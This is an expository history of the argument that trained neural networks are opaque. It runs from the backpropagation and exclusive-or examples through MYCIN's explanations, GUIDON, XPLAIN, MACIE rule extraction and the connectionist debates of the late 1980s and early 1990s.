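# Why Opaque Neural Networks Are Hard to Trust and Hard to Learn From: The Explainability Argument Since the 1990s

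## What makes a trained neural network hard to explain

An artificial neural network is a computer model that turns input numbers into output numbers by passing them through layers of simple units. It learns its behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's instructions. By the mid-1990s, one network had learned to steer a vehicle and another to recognise genes in DNA. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, cites both tasks as ones that would have been hard to program by hand.

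A trained neural network gives answers without reasons that a person can read. Everything it has learned is stored as a long list of numbers, and a person can inspect every one of them and still not see why the network gives the outputs it does. Such a model is called opaque or, more commonly, a black box. Since the early 1990s, researchers have drawn two conclusions from this opacity. The trust claim is that people cannot, or should not, be confident in a network that cannot explain its outputs. The transfer claim is that what an opaque network has learned cannot readily be passed to people or to other systems. Towell and Shavlik (1993) made both claims in the opening paragraph of *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* to motivate a method that turns networks into rules.

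### How a network computes

A unit holds a single number, its activation, usually between 0 and 1. The input units take their activations from the case at hand: a patient's cholesterol level, say, or the letter at one position in a stretch of DNA. Every later unit works out its own activation from the units that feed it. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number, and each unit has a bias, which sets how readily it switches on. The unit multiplies every incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and adds the bias:

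net input = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + bias

It then squashes this sum into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, most often the logistic function:

activation = 1 / (1 + e^(−net input))

A net input of 0 gives an activation of 0.5, a net input of 5 gives about 0.993, and a net input of −5 gives about 0.007. The unit therefore behaves like a switch that moves gradually between off and on.

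A neural network's hidden units lie between its input units and output units. A designer decides what the inputs and outputs stand for, but not what the hidden units stand for. In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) define hidden units as those whose desired states the task does not specify, so the training procedure has to determine what they represent.

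The procedure they describe is backpropagation. It begins with small random weights. In a forward pass the network computes its outputs for a training example, and the program compares these with the correct ones; the error E is half the sum of the squared differences. In a backward pass the program works from the outputs towards the inputs and calculates, by the chain rule of calculus, how much E would change if each weight rose a little. Every weight then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

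change in w = −ε · ∂E/∂w

where ε is a small constant. The program repeats this over all the examples, often more than a thousand times. The error term measures only how close the outputs come to the correct answers. Nothing in it favours weights that a person could read.

### A network small enough to read

The exclusive-or function takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network without hidden units cannot compute it. Suppose the network output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeded some threshold t, and 0 otherwise. The output must be 0 when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must be 1 when either input alone is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. Their sum then also exceeds t, so the network wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

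Two hidden units solve the problem. The first, h₁, is active if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5, and the second, h₂, is active if x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. The output is active if h₁ − h₂ exceeds 0.5.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These units are hard switches, but sigmoid units give nearly the same output. With weights of 10 and −10 instead of 1 and −1, and biases of −5, −15 and −5, the output is about 0.99 where it should be 1 and about 0.01 where it should be 0.

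Each unit in this network has a simple meaning. The unit h₁ means "at least one input is on", h₂ means "both inputs are on", and the output means "at least one, but not both". Someone who has read these three descriptions knows everything the network does, could compute its answers without it, and could teach the function to somebody else. If all networks were like this one, neither the trust claim nor the transfer claim would arise.

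The design is the two-input case of a scheme in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a longer chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams from the same year. Their networks had to detect whether an odd number of inputs was on, and training produced hidden units that count the active inputs. One unit comes on when at least one input is active, the next when at least two are, and so on. (In the four-input solution printed in the chapter, the units count the inputs that are off, which works just as well.) So training does sometimes produce units with plain meanings, but the weights in the table above were chosen by a designer who already had the names in mind.

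### Why the names run out

One difficulty is that an input's effect can depend on the other inputs. In the exclusive-or function, turning x₁ on switches the output on if x₂ is off, but switches it off if x₂ is on, so x₁'s contribution can't be stated without knowing x₂. Mirror symmetry is a harder case. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a string of six inputs reads the same in both directions, and noted in their 1986 letter that one input alone gives no evidence either way. Their network solved the task elegantly with two hidden units. The weights on each side of the midpoint are in the ratio 1:2:4, and mirrored positions have weights of equal size and opposite sign, so only a symmetrical string cancels to zero. Even two hidden units therefore need a lengthy explanation. In a larger network, Craven notes, the effect of one feature may depend on the values of many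 others, and it may reverse direction.

Neural networks are also hard to explain when their representations are distributed, meaning that each concept is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many concepts. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to activate the units for the right relatives. The 24 input units for people all fed the same six hidden units, so the network represented Colin, like the other 23 people, with a pattern across those six rather than a single unit. The researchers could still interpret some of the hidden units. One separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family.

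That success came partly because the researchers already knew the family trees, and so knew what to look for, and partly because they shrank every weight slightly after each step to make the result easier to interpret. When people do not yet understand a subject, the hidden units may not match any feature they have a word for. A hidden unit can also take values between on and off. In one experiment in the chapter by Rumelhart and colleagues, four input patterns had to pass through a single hidden unit, and training gave each pattern its own level of activation, two of them between off and fully on.

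Different weights can also compute the same function. This is always true in a trivial sense, because swapping h₁ and h₂ along with their connections reorders the weights without changing the outputs. More importantly, two networks can compute the same function in different ways. The chapter describes a hand-designed exclusive-or network whose single hidden unit comes on when both inputs are on and suppresses the output. In another, which backpropagation found after 558 sweeps through the four input patterns, the hidden unit comes on when neither input is on. Both networks give the same output for every input, so knowing exactly what a network computes is not enough to know how it computes it.

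This ambiguity can persist even for a particular trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute exclusive-or. It had two hidden layers of three units each; a fully connected network of that shape has 18 weights. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, so they ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that reproduced the function perfectly. For each of these, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates that fitted the recorded activations. They found an average of about 536 readings per sub-network, not counting those that merely swapped the labels 0 and 1.

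How much this result matters is debatable. Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it, even if it is not the only one. They also found fewer explanations when a network had to learn several functions at once, and large networks may differ from toy ones. But the result counts against the idea that networks are opaque only because they are large.

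Size makes the problem worse. The hand-built exclusive-or network has six weights and three biases. The network of Towell and Shavlik had to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA where the protein RNA polymerase binds and starts the expression of a gene. Each example was a sequence of 57 nucleotides (A, G, T or C). The network had four input units for each position, or 228 in all, and about 3,000 links. It was an ordinary research network for 1993, and it was easier to read than most because Towell and Shavlik had built it from existing biological rules. Many of its units therefore had names before training began, unlike the units of a network that starts from random weights.

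### Trees and rules

A model can be learned from examples and still be easy to explain. A program builds a decision tree by repeatedly splitting the examples, each time choosing the test that leaves the least uncertainty about the right answer. Craven's illustrative example is a small, made-up tree that sorts patients into "disease" and "okay". The first test is the resting electrocardiogram, which has three possible results. Depending on the result, the next test may be the patient's sex or whether cholesterol exceeds 200. Each patient follows one path to an answer, and the tests along it are in terms a doctor would use.

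An if-then rule is readable for the same reason. Under the rules that went into the promoter network, roughly stated, a sequence is a promoter if it has the right contact sites and the right conformation. It has the contact sites if it has both a "minus 35" site and a "minus 10" site. One way to have a "minus 35" site is to have the letters TTGACA starting 36 places before the point where the gene's transcription would begin. A biologist can check each rule against the literature, or correct one without changing the others.

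Like neural networks, Bayesian networks, which represent probabilities on a graph, have many real-valued parameters. Craven observes that they can still be quite comprehensible because their nodes usually correspond to specific features of the problem. A neural network's hidden units mostly lack that correspondence. Models in logical form can also be hard to understand, and Towell and Shavlik warn that a large enough set of rules can be impossible to follow.

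Readable rules may also be inaccurate. Towell and Shavlik had 106 sequences, half of them promoters, and the biological rules as first written classified every sequence as a non-promoter, so they were right only half the time. The network trained from those same rules did better. People usually accept opacity because networks predict more accurately than the readable alternatives on some problems.

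### Three things called "explaining"

Complaints that networks cannot explain themselves run together three different requests.

One kind of explanation describes the whole model by stating the conditions under which it gives each answer. For example, "exactly one input is on" completely describes the exclusive-or network. The transfer claim depends mostly on this kind of explanation, since a person who wants to learn from a network needs the general pattern rather than the answer to one case.

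People may also want an explanation of a single output, such as why a patient was classified as "disease". Craven treats this as a separate need because people in some fields want to understand particular classifications and have no use for the complete model. For a decision tree, the path that the patient's case followed is a sufficient explanation. A neural network also leaves a complete and exact record of the steps that led to its output, but for the promoter network this record consists of about 3,000 multiplications and the resulting sums, which nobody can use as an explanation.

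A justification, by contrast, is a reason to accept the output or the rule behind it. The trace of the promoter rules shows that a sequence counted as having a contact site because it contained TTGACA in the right place. The rule doesn't include the reason those letters matter, which comes from published research on where RNA polymerase binds. Rules can also be fully described and traced without being justified. Anyone could describe the first version of the promoter rules in full and account for each of its 106 answers step by step, but its answers for all 53 promoters were wrong. People who press the trust claim often want a justification, while the available remedies usually supply a description or a trace.

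### Opacity and secrecy

People also call a system a "black box" when its owners will not let anyone look inside, but secrecy is a different problem from opacity. If a bank scores loan applicants with a ten-line decision tree and keeps the tree to itself, the model is secret but not opaque, since anyone who obtained the ten lines would understand them. The symmetry network of Rumelhart and colleagues is not secret, since its weights and biases have been in print since 1986, but a reader still needs the caption to see how they work.

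Secrecy and opacity need different remedies. A law or a contract can end secrecy by forcing the owner to disclose the model. Disclosure does much less to reduce opacity, as Méloux and colleagues found when studying a network whose 18 weights they could all see. When a company keeps an opaque network secret, both problems are present, and an outsider who obtains the file may still not understand how the network works.

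## Before 1990: expert systems that gave reasons

People wanted programs to explain their advice before they complained that neural networks were opaque. This demand developed around expert systems, programs that gave advice using a specialist's knowledge, which people had written down, usually as if-then rules. One of the best known was MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University built in the 1970s to help physicians identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose an antibiotic.

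MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, its main developer, had added a command called RULE, which displayed the Lisp code for the rule the program was using. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the team's history of the project, people at the weekly research meetings pointed out that showing the rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to the physician using it. The team drew further encouragement from a 1973 essay by Gorry, a researcher at MIT. His group had a program that made good decisions about acute kidney failure, but he argued that experts could use and improve such a program directly only if it explained its reasons in terms a physician could understand. Randall Davis then replaced RULE with a command called WHY and added a second, HOW.

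### One consultation with MYCIN

A MYCIN rule links a few findings to a conclusion. Under RULE009, for example, if an organism is round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria. The .8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the findings are certain.

The program works backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and tries the rules that could settle it. If a rule depends on something unknown, the program makes finding that out a new goal, and either tries more rules or asks the physician. It records every goal in a tree, along with the questions and rules it used for that goal and whether each rule succeeded. The physician can use WHY to move up the tree towards the main goal and HOW to move down to the evidence.

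*Methods for Generating Explanations*, a paper by Scott, Clancey and colleagues first published in 1977, reproduces a consultation with MYCIN. The fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the physician types WHY. MYCIN prints its current goal, which is to determine the organism's category, and the rule it is trying, RULE037. It lists the conditions that already hold separately from the one still open. The organism is known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). The open condition is that the patient caught the infection outside hospital. If that also holds, there is strong evidence (.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes E. coli, and weak evidence (.1) that it is Pseudomonas aeruginosa.

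The physician types WHY again, this time to ask why the category matters. The program answers with RULE003, which it is using one level up to determine the organism's identity. One of the rule's conditions already holds because the blood culture came from a sterile source. If the organism also matches at least one member of its category in its response to air, there is strong evidence (.9) that each matching member is the organism's identity. The hospital question therefore helps determine the category, which supplies the candidates for the identity.

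Next the physician checks the evidence, using HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative. The reply cites RULE027, which gave a certainty of .8 to "facultative" and .2 to "anaerobic", so the condition that the first answer listed as established was only the more likely of two possibilities. The physician uses HOW 1.1 to ask the same about the gram stain, and the program prints "You said so", with the number of the question that the physician had answered. The stored tree shows that RULE037 and RULE003 both later succeeded, so the physician must have answered that the infection began outside hospital.

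Physicians could also question the program after it gave its advice. In another example from Scott and colleagues, someone asks how MYCIN knows that an organism is E. coli. The user had suggested E. coli earlier, with a certainty of .3. MYCIN lists the rules that raised this certainty to .47 (RULE021), then .55 (RULE084) and finally .74 (RULE003). Someone else asks why the program ruled out streptococcus. The only rule that could have led to streptococcus, RULE033, requires a round organism, and this one was definitely a rod.

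These explanations were possible because the rules were uniform. The builders composed every rule from a library of 60 primitive functions and wrote an English template for each function, so the program could translate any rule, including those they added later. The explanations were also faithful, since MYCIN printed the rules that had produced its advice. A trace of a trained network's computation is just as exact, but it contains no medical terms to translate.

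### What physicians asked for

MYCIN's builders were convinced that physicians would not accept advice without explanations, and they largely blamed the lack of explanations for the rejection of earlier statistical programs. They acknowledge in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the project's history, that they could not prove this without controlled studies in a clinic. In 1980 they instead asked physicians what they wanted.

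Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981) reports a survey of 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had signed up for a Stanford tutorial on medical computing and received the questionnaire about a month before it. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford medical faculty and affiliated physicians nearby, 41% of whom replied. The questionnaire included 15 statements about what a computer consultant should be able to do, which physicians rated on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

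| A consultation program should… | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| be able to explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
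| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Explanation ranked first among the 15 statements, and the physicians' ratings varied least on it. Half of those who attended the tutorial filled in the questionnaire again afterward. Their demands had risen overall, but the order of importance had not changed. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave "dogmatic advice", even if the program was accurate.

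The table does not show that physicians preferred explanation to accuracy, because they rated each statement separately and never had to choose between a program that explained itself and one that was right more often. The two statements about accuracy concerned perfection, and a physician could reject perfection as an unreasonable demand while still caring a great deal about how often a program was wrong. The sample was also narrow. Teach and Shortliffe accept that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians across the country, although they see no reason to expect markedly different results from a national survey.

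Above all, the physicians were rating statements about programs in general, not deciding whether to follow a program's advice about a patient. Their stated preferences may not predict what they would use, or whether an explanation would lead them to accept good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers have studied the second question in experiments since the 1990s.

MYCIN could explain its advice, the feature that physicians ranked first, but this was not enough to bring it into regular use. Physicians never used it routinely to care for patients. Its builders blamed practical obstacles. Most physicians already seemed satisfied with the way they chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, they had to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to a long series of questions, many of them about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A consultation could take half an hour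 to an hour. For their next program, ONCOCIN, which advised on cancer chemotherapy, the builders cut the physician's time at the terminal to between five and seven minutes and had the program replace a form that physicians otherwise filled in by hand. Limited clinical use began in 1981.

### The reasons behind the rules

The limits of MYCIN's explanations became clear when the Stanford group tried to teach with them. William Clancey, who had worked on the explanation facility, built a tutoring program called GUIDON to teach MYCIN's rules to medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) describes his surprise at how little the facility could do for a student.

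One of his examples is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a patient under eight years old. MYCIN could apply the rule and print it, but could not give the reason for it. Tetracycline binds in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A physician needs to know this to weigh stained teeth against a dangerous infection that no other available drug will treat, and so to decide whether to make an exception.

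The same was true of RULE543, which links steroid treatment in a patient with bacterial meningitis to E. coli and two similar organisms. In one consultation, a user typed WHY three times and traced a question about the patient's general resistance to infection back to this rule. The trace could go no further, so it left out the step that steroids weaken the immune response and make a patient vulnerable to bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body.

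Even a correct trace could mislead. Some of MYCIN's rules required that a patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. A student might take the age condition for medical evidence, when the rule's author had added it only to stop the program from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. The order of questions was just as misleading. MYCIN asked about alcoholism before steroids because it tried RULE535 before RULE543, and those numbers reflected only the order in which people had typed in the rules. The order of conditions within a rule often did reflect a physician's strategy, but nobody had recorded the strategy, so MYCIN could not explain either ordering.

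Clancey found that it was hard to get the reasons for the rules from the experts. Physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or they produced a reason so slowly and tentatively that they had clearly not been using it. The intermediate steps are the same in every case, so an experienced physician doesn't need to go through them. A causal explanation also has no natural end, and the one for tetracycline soon reaches the chemistry of molecular bonds. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people when it gets to something they already understand. He wrote a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the familiar course of an infection. For the rule about alcoholism, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and leaves the patient more susceptible to infection.

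An explanation can be satisfying and useful for teaching but still be false. Medical students had long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Clancey notes that biological research had discredited this account, but it still helped students remember a correct rule. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues had thought of justifications as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) instead described them as after-the-fact rationales, which help people see why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it, but do not prove it.

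In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) tried to keep the missing reasons from the start. His test case was a program that advised on digitalis, a heart drug whose toxic dose is only slightly above its useful one. When users of the original program asked why it needed a patient's blood calcium level, it printed its chain of goals: it was beginning therapy, so it was checking for sensitivities, so it was checking for sensitivity due to calcium. It could also describe the calculation, which multiplied the dose by a "factor of reduction" of 0.75 if the calcium level was above 10. It could not explain what calcium had to do with digitalis. Swartout compared such a program to a cook who follows a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmers had needed to know why calcium mattered in order to write the program, but the program could run without that knowledge.

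His solution was to have a computer write the advice program and record how it did so. He gave this automatic programmer two bodies of knowledge. One held medical facts, such as that high calcium, low potassium and digitalis each make it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its normal pacemaker, which can lead to a fatal rhythm. The other held general methods, such as the principle that the program should check for any finding that adds to a drug's dangerous effect and reduce the dose if it is present. The automatic programmer searched the facts for findings that fitted this principle, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a check for each. It also recorded which fact and principle had led to each check.

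With that record, the new program could answer the question about calcium properly. It printed that high calcium, like digitalis, disturbs the heart's pacing, so the program would lower the dose if calcium was high, just as it would for low potassium. Swartout's examples show a clear improvement over the old answers, though he did not test whether physicians trusted or understood the program better. The justification also depends on facts that people supply, and a mistaken fact would produce an equally fluent justification for bad advice.

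This remedy has no direct counterpart for a neural network. XPLAIN could store the reasoning behind each step because each step was the result of reasoning. Backpropagation changes a weight only to lower the error, so even a complete training history would contain no statement about calcium or the heart.

### Standards for programs that learn

Physicians supplied MYCIN's rules, and Swartout supplied XPLAIN's facts and principles. When a program learns from examples, no person writes the resulting knowledge, so no author can explain what it means. In the 1980s, two researchers proposed standards for what such a program should produce.

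Ryszard Michalski's 1983 comprehensibility postulate requires the results of learning to be symbolic descriptions, similar in meaning and structure to those a human expert might produce from the same examples. Each component should make sense as a single "chunk" of information that a person can put directly into ordinary language.

A list of weights fails this test. To pass, a network would need hidden units that each stood for something a specialist could name, along with a statement of how those things combine. The small exclusive-or network comes close once someone has named its units. For Towell and Shavlik's promoter network, someone would have to turn the weights into statements about DNA that a biologist could follow. Even those statements might not satisfy the postulate, which requires a description to resemble an expert's as well as be readable. If a network found a pattern that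 no biologist would have thought of, a clear description of it could fail on a strict reading, even though people would have more to learn from that pattern than from one they already knew.

Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, considered displaying the rules behind an expert system's action a somewhat trivial but quite effective way to explain it. He demanded more of learning programs, for which he published three criteria in 1988. A program meets the weak criterion if it uses data to improve its performance on later data. The strong criterion also requires it to express what it has learned in explicit symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion further requires that people be able to use that symbolic form to improve their own performance.

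Neural networks can meet the weak criterion, which requires only better results on new cases. A network on its own fails the strong criterion unless a printout of its weights counts as symbolic, and if that counted, the criterion would exclude almost nothing. To meet the strong criterion, a network would need a second procedure to turn its weights into rules, and people would then need to know whether the rules and the network gave the same answers.

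Testing the ultra-strong criterion requires an experiment on people. For the promoter network, biologists would study whatever it had produced and then try to recognise promoters without it. They would have to do better than colleagues who had studied the original DNA sequences for the same amount of time, since practice alone might improve their scores. Researchers did not run tests of this kind until decades later.

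Of the standards proposed in the 1980s, this one is closest to the transfer claim, but a rule can be readable without meeting it. The tetracycline rule is explicit and symbolic, yet Clancey thought students needed to know the reason behind it, if only to remember it. The standard is less useful for judging the trust claim, because a false explanation might well meet it. "Bacteria eat glucose" is false, but it helps students interpret a test correctly.

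## 1986 to 1992: networks that learned without stating rules

Before backpropagation, people usually had to supply any features a network needed beyond the raw inputs. *Learning Internal Representations*, by Rumelhart and colleagues, points out, for example, that a network without hidden units can compute exclusive-or if someone adds a third input that is 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1. Weights of 1, 1 and −2 with a threshold of 0.5 then give the right answers. Whoever adds the third input already knows that "both on" matters and can explain it.

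In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) notes that many networks had generalised sensibly from one concept to another only because the experimenter had given similar patterns of activity to the right concepts. He showed that a network could learn these patterns itself. This saved the designer work, but anyone who wanted to know what the patterns stood for, including the designer, now had to examine the trained network.

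### Reading the hidden units

Hinton's demonstration was a network that learned two family trees. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs contained nothing about anyone's nationality, generation or branch of the family. Hinton recognised that a program that learned only which inputs and outputs occurred together would have done badly on new questions. Training had paired the person in such a question with other people but never with the right answer, so the correlations would have favoured wrong answers.

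The first layer of hidden units was the easiest to interpret because its inputs stood for named people. *Knowledge Extraction From Neural Networks* (Baron, 1994) describes one unit that registered nationality, because people in the same position in the two trees, such as Colin in the English tree and Alfonso in the Italian one, had opposite weights. The network's two other hidden layers took their input from hidden units, which nobody could name as directly.

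Gorman and Sejnowski's 1988 network classified sonar echoes as coming from a metal cylinder or a rock of similar shape. Each input gave the strength of the echo at one frequency. They settled on a version with three hidden units. To interpret a unit, they multiplied each input by its weight, which showed how much each frequency in a particular echo pushed the unit on or off.

Most of what they found can be stated as a rule. The weights at the highest and lowest frequencies were negative, so an echo spread over a wide band switched the hidden units off. Between these extremes, bands of positive and negative weights alternated. Their effects cancelled out if the echo's strength rose or fell gradually, but not if it fell sharply. Cylinders generally returned wide-band echoes and rocks narrow-band ones. If no hidden unit came on, the output bias made the network answer "cylinder", but even a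 weak response from one hidden unit was enough to make it answer "rock".

The network also recognised some rocks whose wide-band echoes broke this rule, because its weights matched the exact positions of the peaks and gaps in those echoes. Gorman and Sejnowski thought this was closer to comparing an echo with a model than to detecting simple features. A sonar operator could learn the rule about bandwidth from their analysis, but the exceptions would be much harder to teach because they depend on the fine detail of particular echoes.

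Bochereau and Bourgine turned part of a network into rules. Their network, which Baron also describes, took a hand of bridge cards as input and produced an opening bid. After training, four of its hidden units each responded mainly to one suit. The researchers replaced nearly equal weights with their average, so that each of these units counted the cards in its suit. The input to another unit depended on the number of points in the hand, a standard measure of its strength. They then treated some units as on-off switches, listed the combinations of inputs that would turn each one on, and derived bidding rules from the lists.

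Bridge players already counted points and suit lengths, and people already had words for nationality and generation. Both analyses show that training can rediscover ideas people know, but they give little evidence of whether anyone would recognise an unfamiliar idea in a set of weights. Baron's reservation was that each analysis was specific to its subject and gave no general method. Researchers developed rule-extraction algorithms to provide one.

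### MACIE and rules made on request

Stephen Gallant, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, wanted a network that could justify its conclusions to a user, as MYCIN did. From 1985 he developed MACIE, short for Matrix Controlled Inference Engine. Its knowledge base was a network, stored as a table of whole-number weights. Gallant (1987) wrote in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy* that the program could draw conclusions from incomplete information, work out which missing fact to ask for, and justify its conclusions with if-then rules. He found it amusing that the knowledge base contained no such rules.

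Every input to a MACIE unit is +1 for true, −1 for false or 0 for unknown. The program multiplies each known input by its weight and adds up the results. A positive total means that the unit's conclusion is true, and a negative total means that it is false. The program does not have to wait for every input, because an unknown one can change the total by no more than the size of its weight. It can therefore reach a conclusion as soon as

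|total from the known inputs| > sum of the sizes of the unknown inputs' weights

Suppose, as an invented example, that a unit stands for "the pump is faulty". It has a bias of 1, which always counts as known, and five inputs:

| Input | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| pressure is low | 5 | true (+1) | +5 |
| flow is normal | −4 | false (−1) | +4 |
| motor is hot | 3 | true (+1) | +3 |
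| filter is old | 2 | false (−1) | −2 |
| pump is noisy | 1 | unknown (0) | 0 |

With the bias, the total is 11. The answer about noise can change it by only 1, so the program concludes that the pump is faulty.

If the user asks why, the program builds a rule by adding the known inputs that counted towards the conclusion one at a time, from the largest weight to the smallest. Low pressure and the bias give 6, but the other four weights add up to 10 and could still reverse the sign. Adding the abnormal flow brings the total to 10 and leaves weights that add up to only 6, too little to reverse the sign. The program then stops and prints "If the pressure is low and the flow is not normal, conclude that the pump is faulty."

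This rule always holds for the unit, since the total cannot fall below 4 when both conditions are met, whatever the other inputs are. But unlike a MYCIN trace, it doesn't show how the unit reached its conclusion, which was by adding up all its inputs, including the evidence from the filter that pointed the other way. A rule with low pressure and a hot motor as its conditions would be just as true, since those two would give 9 against a possible 7.

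Such rules are short only if a few weights are much larger than the rest. If a unit had 20 inputs with equal weights and no bias, a rule would need 11 conditions to ensure that the other nine inputs could not change the result. The inputs also need meaningful names for the rules to be readable. In Gallant's medical network, as Baron describes it, the input units stood for symptoms, the hidden units for diseases and the output units for treatments, except for a few extra units that helped the network tell cases apart. The designer had chosen these meanings, so the rules were in medical terms. For a network that had learned its own hidden units, the same procedure would produce conditions such as "hidden unit 4 is true".

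Doctors judged the medical rules "reasonable", but Baron found no other results to report. Gallant offered the system to help the people who build expert systems, not to replace them, because many of the rules it could produce were not useful.

Gallant argued for using a network because some knowledge is hard to write as rules. His 1987 example is an imaginary company that makes lemonade from hydrogen, oxygen and lemons. The machinery can fail in eight ways, and each of its eight gauges gives a false reading between 5% and 25% of the time. Someone writing a rule for a hydrogen fault would have to decide whether a suspicious reading on one of the two hydrogen gauges was enough or both were necessary, and how certain to be. The rule would also ignore the other gauges, even though a hydrogen fault affects them too.

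Gallant instead listed the readings that each fault would produce on perfect gauges and trained a network on these examples, adding random errors as he went. Training took about a minute. The network got about 810 of every 1,000 test cases right, compared with 513 for always giving the most common answer. It could diagnose a hydrogen fault even when both hydrogen gauges looked normal, if the other readings fitted the pattern. Gallant doubted that anyone could write a comparable system by hand, but he did not build one to test this.

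The network could also be used to choose which unknown inputs to request. In another small example from the same paper, the program picks whichever of three conclusions has the highest total. The totals so far are 1, −3 and 4, and two inputs are still unknown. Those inputs can change the gap between the second and third totals by at most 2, and the gap is 7, so the program rules out the second conclusion. It then requests only one of the inputs, because that value decides between the first and third conclusions regardless of the other input.

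### Whether a network needs rules

MACIE's network worked without its rules, which were for the user's benefit. Many connectionists, researchers who modelled the mind with neural networks, thought that people often worked without rules too. Rumelhart, James McClelland and Paul Smolensky held that behaviour can follow a regular pattern without the mind storing or consulting a rule for it. Many weak influences act on each response at once, and together they usually produce what a rule would have predicted. Smolensky argued that rules can describe people's underlying competence, but that people's actual performance will typically depart from it.

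Reading aloud became a test case. English readers can pronounce both invented words such as "slint" and words such as "yacht" that break the usual rules of spelling. Many psychologists explained this by proposing two mental routes, one that applies spelling-to-sound rules to invented words and one that looks up exceptions in a mental dictionary. Coltheart recounts in *Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology* that Seidenberg and McClelland rejected both the rules and the dictionary in 1989. They trained a network with one hidden layer to turn letters into sounds and claimed that this single route could handle both kinds of word.

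If they were right, neat rules extracted from such a network would only approximate what it did. Smolensky still worked on a way to extract rules. *The Connectionist Scientist Game*, which he published in 1991 with Clayton McMillan and Michael Mozer, treats training as scientific research. The network learns from examples for a while, then a program extracts explicit rules from its weights as hypotheses about the subject. The program tests these hypotheses by putting them back into the network and continuing the training.

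Their network, RuleNet, learned to rewrite short strings of letters. In an example Baron gives, one rule applies to strings with A in first place and G in third. It moves the third letter to the front, leaves the second where it is, and puts B at the end, so AEG becomes GEB. The network's condition units respond to particular letters in particular places, and each is linked to a grid of weights that rewrites the string in one way. Ordinary training produces intermediate values that don't correspond to any rule, so from time to time the program forces the weights into a form that does. For instance, a block of weights must either copy a letter unchanged or ignore it.

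McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky (1991) call this step iterative projection in *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*. It also improved learning. RuleNet handled new strings better than the other neural networks they tried. In the simulations Baron reports, it recovered exactly as many rules as the experimenters had used to generate the examples. Rules therefore helped the network to learn, at least in a domain that the researchers had built out of rules. The results don't show that a network trained on sonar echoes would contain rules as clear as these.

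Towell and Shavlik wanted rules for more practical reasons. In 1991 they made both the trust claim and the transfer claim, and they repeated them two years later.

### When a network counts as a theory

Psychologists had their own version of the transfer problem, since they could build a network that read aloud or recognised words much as people do and still not know what it revealed about reading. McCloskey (1991), in *Networks and Theories*, argued that a connectionist network is neither a theory nor a simulation of one, although it may help researchers to develop theories. For that, they have to find out why the network performs as it does. The cause could be the psychological idea they meant to test or an incidental choice such as the number of hidden units.

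Coltheart showed how hard this was for reading. He distinguished between the network architecture, which is the layers and connections that the modeller designs, and the functional architecture, which is how the trained network divides up the task. Psychologists care about the functional architecture, which backpropagation determines. When Plaut and McClelland trained a new reading network in 1993, they had to analyse it to find out whether it had developed two routes of its own, with some hidden units reserved for exceptional words. They found no units reserved for these words. But the network had only 100 hidden units and about 700 exceptional words to learn, so Coltheart thought the result might have been different with more units.

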